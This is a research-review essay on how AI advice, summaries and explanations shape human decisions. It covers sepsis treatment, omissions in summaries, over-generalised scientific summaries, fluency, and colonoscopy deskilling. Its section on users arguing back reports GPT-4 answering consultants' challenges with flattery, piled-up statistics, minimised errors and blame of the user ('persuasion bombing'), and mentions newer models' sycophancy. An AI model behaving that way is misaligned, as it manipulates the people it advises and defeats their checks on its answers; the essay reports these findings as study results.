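Cachon recommends a different skill, judging which tasks the AI handles reliably. A radiologist who knows which conditions the tool reads well can delegate those and concentrate on the rest. This makes it easier to stay vigilant because errors are no longer rare in the cases the radiologist inspects. The approach works only if the tool's weaknesses are predictable.

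### When advice changes a decision without being accepted

A study of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, shows why an adviser's average record can mislead. Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that finds similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better estimated outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. But on three of four measures of complexity, its estimated outcomes in complex cases were worse than the doctors', though the estimates were too uncertain to show that the tool was worse.

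The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician worked through four to six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatment plans, and received advice on all but one case. Some saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the tool's output, had rated every plan beforehand.

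Without advice, physicians chose a plan with the experts' top rating 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). They did so 47.9% of the time when given options to consider and 42.9% when given options to avoid. If they had always followed the single recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated plan only 31.8% of the time. A doctor who knew only the tool's overall record would have had good reason to defer to it, but by always doing so in these cases would have done about 15 points worse than unaided colleagues.

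Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, whereas unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%. The shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so some of it looks like over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, those who saw it also seemed to move towards plans one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different choice of vasopressors. They chose these neighbouring plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians (p = 0.09), and the neighbouring plans were far more likely to have the top rating than plans further away.

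A hospital that logged only whether doctors followed the tool would record each of those choices as an override. But the advice probably influenced many of them, and the influence was useful. The researchers suspect that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. One wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". This explanation is plausible, but only seven of the 158 who left comments said anything similar.

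The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard. If the tool had recommended a better treatment than the panel did, the study would have counted the recommendation as an error and any physician who followed it as over-reliant. This problem will become more common as tools improve, because researchers can measure over-reliance only where someone can establish the right answer without the tool.

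## What a summary leaves out

In the sepsis study, advice probably influenced doctors who never accepted it. A summary can influence a decision without giving any advice, because whoever writes it has to judge which facts matter and drop the rest. That judgement is already part of weighing the evidence. Even operators who can override a recommendation they dislike can't correct for an omission they don't know about.

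### A night shift in two sentences

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, A and B, and needs one of them running at all times. The night shift leaves this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Pump B running, bearing at 79 °C (alarm limit 75 °C). |
| 22:25 | Greased B's bearing. |
| 22:50 | B still at 79 °C. Started A, stopped B. |
| 23:40 | B at 52 °C, alarm cleared. |
| 03:00 | B at 31 °C. Fitter thinks the grease fixed it. |
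| 05:30 | A due out at 08:00 for a new seal. B to take over. |

A language model might plausibly produce this summary:

> Pump B's bearing overheated at 22:10 but returned to normal after greasing and has stayed cool since. Pump A is due out of service at 08:00 for a new seal, and B will take over.

The day supervisor has to decide whether to release pump A to the fitters. Pump B cooled down because the night shift switched it off, and it hasn't run since. That is a very good reason to refuse, but it appears only in the log. From the summary, it seems that B had a fault and somebody fixed it. A careful supervisor would start B and watch the bearing for an hour while A is still available. If B overheats after the fitters have taken A apart, the plant has no cooling.

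The summary omits the decisive fact, which the log records in two words, "stopped B". A supervisor who checked each sentence against the log might still approve the summary, because nothing in it is false.

The log also contains weaker clues that could have prompted a closer look. A bearing at 31 °C is suspiciously cold for a working pump, but "stayed cool" makes the anomaly sound like good news. The bearing was just as hot 25 minutes after the greasing and cooled only after the pump stopped, yet "after greasing" in the summary suggests that the grease cooled it. The fitter only *thinks* the grease worked, which would tell an alert reader that nobody has tested it. If a second fitter had blamed a worn bearing, the two explanations would have given the supervisor a reason to investigate, unless the summary kept only the likelier one.

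A supervisor who releases pump A without opening the log makes an omission error, as students did in the cockpit experiment when their aid gave no prompt. Training did not reduce those errors, so a general warning that summaries are incomplete may not help much either.

### Research findings that lose their limits

Summaries of research can also leave out the scope of a finding, meaning the people, doses and period it covers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category without giving a quantity, stated the result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

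One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor planning to prescribe it for years could not tell from the summary that the result covered only 26 weeks.

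The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts had one. The first four models date from the start of the study in January 2024, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six in March 2025.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
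| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy, the first thing a worried user would try, made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chatbot websites don't offer that setting.

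Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude for scientific summaries because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The case is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for Claude 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts, and only one fewer per hundred did so than for ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly. That difference is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

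People also exaggerate research, so the comparison with human summaries matters more. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and found that the experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, that ratio would give about 68% for the models, which is a little over twice the experts' share rather than five times.

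The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which few doctors would notice, let alone act on. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and nobody used the summaries to make a decision. Their results are good evidence that these models often removed the limits of a finding, but they don't show how often this would mislead a reader.

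### Whether newer models do better

In that study, newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. But March 2025 is a long time ago for language models, and later evidence on summarising in general is mixed.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five more recent models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source than those of all five models, but the models' summaries tended to be more coherent. Readers can judge coherence from the summary alone but need the source to judge faithfulness, so the models' advantage is easier to notice. The comparison doesn't measure over-generalisation separately, so it can't show whether newer models do it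 less.

The results also depend on the task. In *Summarization of Narrative Clinical Data of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, graders rated Llama 2 less accurate than human authors but found no significant difference for Llama 3.3, the model with the worst record on scope in the table above. The models' most common errors were false statements, followed by omissions. The graders' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for accuracy but only 0.41 for thoroughness. Experts evidently agree more easily that a statement is wrong than that something important is missing, so omissions may be hard to count.

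### What readers do with a distorted summary

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested readers in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, though the readers were shoppers rather than operators. Language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews, and another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

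UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes tests of GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, the largest being Gemma-3-27B. The researchers then recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%, although the university describes it as 32% more likely.

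However, the summaries were atypical. Alessa and colleagues explained to the paper's reviewers that they showed people only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Readers of those summaries would also have paid 4.5% more for the same product. The experiment shows that people act on a misleading summary when they have no other information. News coverage wrongly presented it as evidence that AI summaries make people buy more in general.

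An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, has figures for a rough estimate of the overall effect. For each of its four models, about 4% of the review summaries had turned positive in this way. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average rise over all summaries would be a little over one point. The models more often turned a positive review neutral. Three did so in 6% to 7% of cases and the fourth in 21%, so the overall effect might well be fewer sales.

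One reviewer objected that a change of tone can be reasonable editing, and that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. An example in the earlier version supports the objection. A customer praises a tablet's apps and speed, complains about its storage, and finally returns it. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but a summary that stresses the complaints seems fair because the customer returned the tablet.

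### Knowing less from the same facts

A summary that keeps the important facts may still leave its reader knowing less. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in *PNAS Nexus*, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic from a language model or from ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

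*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments were designed. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden using either ChatGPT or Google. The second, with 1,979 people, addressed the objection that the web contains more information. Everyone could enter one query and got the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment, on healthier living, compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview.

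*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that people who read AI summaries spent less time learning and felt they learned less. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar from person to person. Independent readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it. Melumad's explanation is that people learn by finding, interpreting and combining sources, and a summary does that work for them. This fits Bainbridge's suspicion of displays that are too clear.

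Adding source links did not remove the difference. Of roughly 800 people who used a version of ChatGPT with links, only about one in four clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

The experiments are suggestive but not conclusive for operators. Participants were paid the same regardless of the quality of their advice, and advice about gardening has no single right answer. Someone with ten minutes to prepare for a decision might also learn more from a summary than from searching. The experiments can't settle this because participants could stop when they liked, and those who read summaries finished sooner.

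### When nobody has time to read the original

The supervisor could have read the six-line log in under a minute. A doctor taking over a patient with 300 pages of notes can't read them all before the ward round, and will skim. A doctor who skims also misses things, and may not know which pages went unread. A good summary might include a detail the doctor would have missed and leave more time to examine the patient.

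A little arithmetic shows when each side is right. Suppose a record contains one decisive detail, which a reader without a summary finds with probability *r*. A summary includes it with probability *k*, and someone reading only the summary notices it there with probability *n*. The summary gives the better chance of finding the detail if:

k × n > r

To take invented numbers, if *k* is 0.8 and *n* is 0.95, the reader of the summary has a 76% chance of catching the decisive detail. That is much lower than the chance from reading six lines carefully, where *r* is close to 1, but much higher than the chance from skimming 300 pages if *r* is 0.3. The real value of *k* may be lower for decisive details than for ordinary ones, because a decisive detail is often an odd remark that doesn't fit the rest of the record.

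Fairly good evidence shows that models can write useful summaries of medical text. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites work by Van Veen and colleagues in which model summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were comparable to medical experts' in 45% of cases and superior in 36%. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a similar result for a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation. But a consensus statement is easy to summarize because the experts behind it have already settled their disagreements. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models were accurate at bounded tasks such as extracting data from trials, but unreliable at combining many sources into a guideline.

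Ratings of summaries don't show how the summaries affect decisions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from the models' errors.

A trial could settle much of this by giving operators real records of different lengths, a realistic time limit and a decision with a known right answer. Researchers would randomly assign operators to receive the record alone, a model's summary alone, both, or an expert's summary with the record. The model summaries should be typical of ordinary use, not selected for their faults as in the shopping experiment. Researchers would then compare decisions separately for summaries that kept the decisive detail and those that didn't, and log how often people given both the model's summary and the record opened the record. If summaries help with long records and do harm with short ones,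 a hospital would need to know how long a record must be before a summary helps. If people given both rarely open the record, the hospital should not count its availability as much of a safeguard.

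## Fluency: why well-written explanations win agreement, right or wrong

Fluency is how easily a text reads and how coherent it seems, regardless of its accuracy. A fluent summary gives readers little reason to open the original record. This is more of a problem when the summary also explains a recommendation, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can look much like one for a right answer.

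### Why good prose passes for knowledge

Psychologists have found that people tend to believe what they can read easily. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements in colours that were easier or harder to read. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true, although colour has no bearing on accuracy. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth* cites this study in a discussion of language models.

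Explanations can also create a false sense of understanding. People often believe they know how something works until someone asks them to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 answered hard science and mathematics problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments that the answers were correct. In 83% of cases, readers said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, though V3 had played no part in reaching it. They said the same of the reasoning R1 wrote before answering in 56.5% of cases.

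Trusting a fluent explanation is fairly sensible when a person wrote it. Someone who can describe a difficult case clearly has usually understood it, and someone who is guessing tends to hesitate or contradict themselves. How much a reader should infer from good prose depends on how often right and wrong answers each come with it:

odds of being right after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers that read well ÷ share of wrong answers that read well)

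Suppose a human adviser is right half the time, and 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer from this adviser has a 67% chance of being right. Writing well takes a language model no extra effort, and training on human approval may favour good prose whether or not the answer is right. If the model is also right half the time, and 99% of its answers are well written whether right or wrong, a well-written answer still has a 50% chance of being right. A reader who trusts good prose from the model as much as good prose from the adviser will be overconfident by 17 percentage points.

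### Screening proposals with and without an explanation

MIT Solve, a programme that backs start-ups with a social purpose, has to screen hundreds of applications a year quickly. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in one of its health competitions, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to pass or reject 48 proposals. They made some decisions unaided, some with a bare recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers assigned these conditions at random.

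Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. This figure mostly reflects the effect of having a recommendation. The effect of the explanation is clearest for good proposals that the AI wrongly recommended rejecting. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in an ESSEC Knowledge interview, *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, that evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also read the explanation overrode it 40% of the time. The explanation therefore tripled the number of good proposals lost, from 20 to 60 per 100 such recommendations.

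Lane and colleagues report that both groups with AI still outperformed unaided evaluators, but that the explanations did not improve quality further. In a later version of the results, described in Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, only the bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of a panel of four experts. The explanations made evaluators pass fewer weak proposals but reject more good ones. That might be acceptable in fraud screening, where a missed case is expensive, but it is bad for a programme looking for unusual ideas.

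The explanations seem to have had little effect on the overall rate of agreement. Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with the AI's recommendation roughly 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, while the decisions of unaided evaluators who never saw the recommendation matched it 54% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, helps explain why the rationale had so little overall effect. It made no difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal or failing it on an objective criterion, but it increased agreement by 12 percentage points when the AI failed a proposal on a subjective criterion, where an evaluator has no fact to check. A manager who monitored only the overall rate would have missed this increase, which occurred in the decisions that most needed human judgement.

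That earlier version was more hopeful about explanations. When the AI failed a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override it, particularly if they were given a rationale, and the researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But evaluators may click more because they already doubt the recommendation, so the pattern doesn't show that explanations encourage scrutiny. The draft also warned that a confident rationale could lead evaluators to accept a recommendation uncritically, which became the main finding of the later versions.

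The effects were similar for experts and non-experts, but the 72 "experts" were people affiliated with MIT Solve, including its financial sponsors, so this is limited evidence that expertise doesn't help. The study counted a decision as correct if it matched the opinion of a small panel, because nobody yet knew which start-ups would succeed. The fall in overrides is large enough to take seriously, but the 48 proposals can have included only a limited number of good ones that the AI rejected.

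### Longer answers and higher confidence

If fluent explanations mislead people, readers should be poor at judging from an explanation whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people, most without specialist knowledge of the subjects. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers could compare these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants never saw.

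When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 assigned the right one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and a version of GPT-4o did so 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore contained some information about whether an answer was right, but far less than the models' own probabilities did.

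The researchers showed 179 of the participants explanations of three lengths. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in the nine-word versions, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score on the same measure was 54% for the long explanations and 57% for the nine-word versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

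Brief expressions of uncertainty helped participants more than long explanations did. When the researchers selected responses in which phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's own probability of being correct, participants estimated considerably more accurately whether the model was right. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. An operator who knows the job could make better use of the warning.

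Readers may also stop noticing when they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more cautious, but still far less cautious than people without AI. The effect was similar whether participants asked for the advice or it appeared automatically, as it does in most advisory tools.

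In a widely quoted comparison by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was first titled "The Persuasion Paradox", but a revision in August 2026 dropped the word "persuasion" altogether. In the revised analysis, error-catching did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support tested (p = 0.055). That result is so close to the usual threshold that it is little evidence that explanations are harmless, but the true gap could be much smaller than the one observed.

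Explanations can also help. In a small test reported in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much one party should trust another. Explanations from a language model increased their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. We would expect this if the explanations were mostly sound, or if readers could check them. For instance, an explanation that shows each step of a calculation makes an arithmetic error easier to find.

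### Separating the style from the reasons

None of these experiments isolates fluency, because explanations also add reasons to a recommendation, and longer explanations usually add more. Good reasons should change people's minds. But if people agreed because the reasons were good, explanations would increase agreement mainly when the tool was right, since right answers generally have better arguments behind them. At MIT Solve, however, explanations made evaluators much more likely to accept wrong rejections.

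Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer to varying style alone. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw the facts of each case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only this, while the other three also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. Explanations in all three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty.

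People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Their accuracy hardly changed, even though following a mostly accurate AI more often should have improved it. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

More persuasive wording did not increase agreement, and in the extreme version agreement tapered off, perhaps because readers disliked the exaggerated language. This suggests that more polished rhetoric doesn't always persuade more people, but it leaves the effect of fluency untested, because even the neutral explanations were easy to read. Testing fluency would require comparing a clear explanation with a clumsy one that gives the same reasons.

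The presence of an explanation may matter more than its style or its reasons. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Eiband and colleagues in which justifications with no useful content still affected people's trust in a system. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) proposes a more direct test of style. The researchers plan to give experts the same flawed analysis in prose of varying eloquence and see who finds the logical error, but they have not yet reported results.

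Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers is much better than the evidence that good prose is the cause. If good prose is the cause, tool designers could help by making the style plainer, but if any one-sided explanation has the same effect, plainer writing will change little. Designers would then have to change what the output contains, for example by adding sources or exposing inconsistencies, both of which have reduced reliance on wrong answers.

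### Showing the model's reasoning

Many current models write out a long passage of reasoning, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products display the trace, or a summary of it, so that users can see how the model reached its answer. The trace does not always match the computation that produced the answer, but it could still help a reader find a mistake.

Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people each solve ten logic problems with help from an AI that was right on only five. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, and those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11. The summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale but did not improve performance. All groups thought they had solved about eight, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for an accurate estimate.

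People who saw the full trace did worse, with 5.46 problems solved, but the trace may not be the reason. They used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that reveals its full reasoning, while the other groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may not have answered participants' follow-up questions equally well. Participants with the full trace also had to press a button to see the final answer. Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group is cleaner because both used GPT-5.

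The experiment by Palod and colleagues suggests a different conclusion. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants could not solve themselves. The AI answered half of the problems incorrectly, and participants had to judge whether each answer was correct. The table adds sensitivity (d'), calculated using the signal detection formula given earlier, with acceptance of a right answer counted as a hit.

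| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace greatly increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so its readers were at least as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as readers of the two-sided arguments. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell the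 difference.

Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a gap of several points could easily be chance. The results are too uncertain to rank the formats, but they give a reason not to treat every kind of explanation as mere persuasion, since even readers who could not solve a problem may have noticed errors in the reasoning.

### When the user argues back

An operator who doubts an answer can ask the tool to justify it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick studied what happened when management consultants at Boston Consulting Group asked GPT-4 to justify its answers. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, as Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*.

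When a consultant questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, the model typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. Some admitted errors but presented them as minor, and at least one blamed the consultant for not supplying data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

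Accounts differ on the size of the study. Walsh, who interviewed the researchers, gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Both are probably right, since Walsh's summary refers to 72 consultants "who attempted to validate" the output, and they may be a subset of the 244. The number of prompts fits this reading, as it averages about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 for 72. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 attempts at validation and reports that the pattern held in all of them.

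The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to these challenges, but weaker evidence that the replies changed anyone's mind. Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no single correct answer, in which case defending the original recommendation was not necessarily a fault. The model's age is a serious objection because *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), which tested how models respond to attempts to change their position, found that newer models tended towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. A newer model might therefore give in to a challenge even when its answer was right, whereas GPT-4 would have defended even a wrong answer. Both studies predate the models now in use, so neither establishes how current models behave.

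Asking a model whether it is sure is informative only if it changes its answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right. An operator learns nothing by asking a model that always keeps its answer or one that always changes it. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is sound in either case.

### Experts who adopt the tool's arguments

In the experiments so far, researchers could usually say which answers were wrong. But much expert work involves choices on which people can reasonably disagree, and a well-argued recommendation may determine what an expert chooses without anyone making an error. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such choices with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to establish what causes what. Each practitioner analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to extend or discontinue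 a policy.

The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The four coin flips predicted 82% of the final policy recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

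This was not over-reliance as defined earlier, because neither option was wrong. The trial also does not show that the arguments persuaded anyone. Some participants may have gone along with the agent because it was doing the work and the choice seemed unimportant. But a second expert is useful partly because they might choose differently, and here the agent's random preference usually determined the choice.

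Most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If an employer asks operators to explain their decisions to check that they are thinking for themselves, the operators could give fluent explanations that came from the tool.

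## Deskilling: skill lost, skill never learned and effort withdrawn

The experiments so far tested people while they had a tool, but deskilling appears only when the tool is off. The word covers three different problems. An operator may lose a skill because the tool now does the work, which is deskilling in the strict sense. An operator who had the tool from the first day may never learn the skill, which is non-acquisition. Or an operator may keep the skill but try less hard without the tool because they have got used to its help. All three lead to poor unaided work, so they are easy to confuse. Telling them apart matters because more practice won't do much for an operator who has the skill but tries less hard.

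### Telling the three apart

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sets out what researchers would have to measure. Let K₀ be a person's unaided ability at the start, and K₁ their unaided ability after a period of using the tool. The change is:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

For an experienced person, a negative ΔK suggests lost skill. A learner's ΔK will usually be positive even with the tool, so we can detect skills they never learned only by comparing them with similar learners who didn't use it.

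Fan's scheme has no separate term for effort, though, and a test measures only what people bother to do. Researchers could check for withdrawn effort by offering half the participants a good bonus for correct answers in the final test. If the bonus closes the gap, the participants still had the skill. A second test after a few weeks of ordinary work without the tool would also help, since effort probably recovers faster than forgotten knowledge.

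A complete experiment would test experienced operators and beginners without the tool, give it to a random half of them for several months, and then test everyone again. That is expensive, and few employers would want to withhold a good tool from half their staff. Each existing study does part of this experiment.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

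Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. In the three months before it was installed, 19 endoscopists (the doctors who do these examinations) had a detection rate of 28.4% over 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, their rate was 22.4% over the 648 examinations they did with the software off, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

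Forgetting is an unlikely cause. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also did 648 examinations without the software in the three months after it was introduced, less than a fifth below the earlier 795. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software left doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. That would be withdrawn effort, despite the word "deskilling" in the paper's title. The most direct evidence of withdrawn effort would be the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out, but the study did not report it, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

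The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment could easily have missed other ways in which the waiting-list patients differed.

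With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors it had already made worse. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, we would also expect lower rates on days both with and without the software. The difference between those days, about three points, could be chance.

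The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could again be chance. There is no obvious reason for software to damage women's skill five times as much as men's. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

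If the doctors did get worse, they probably missed mainly less serious growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues said their study was a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies in Japan and Norway

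*Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review mentioned earlier, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for deskilling and did not find it.

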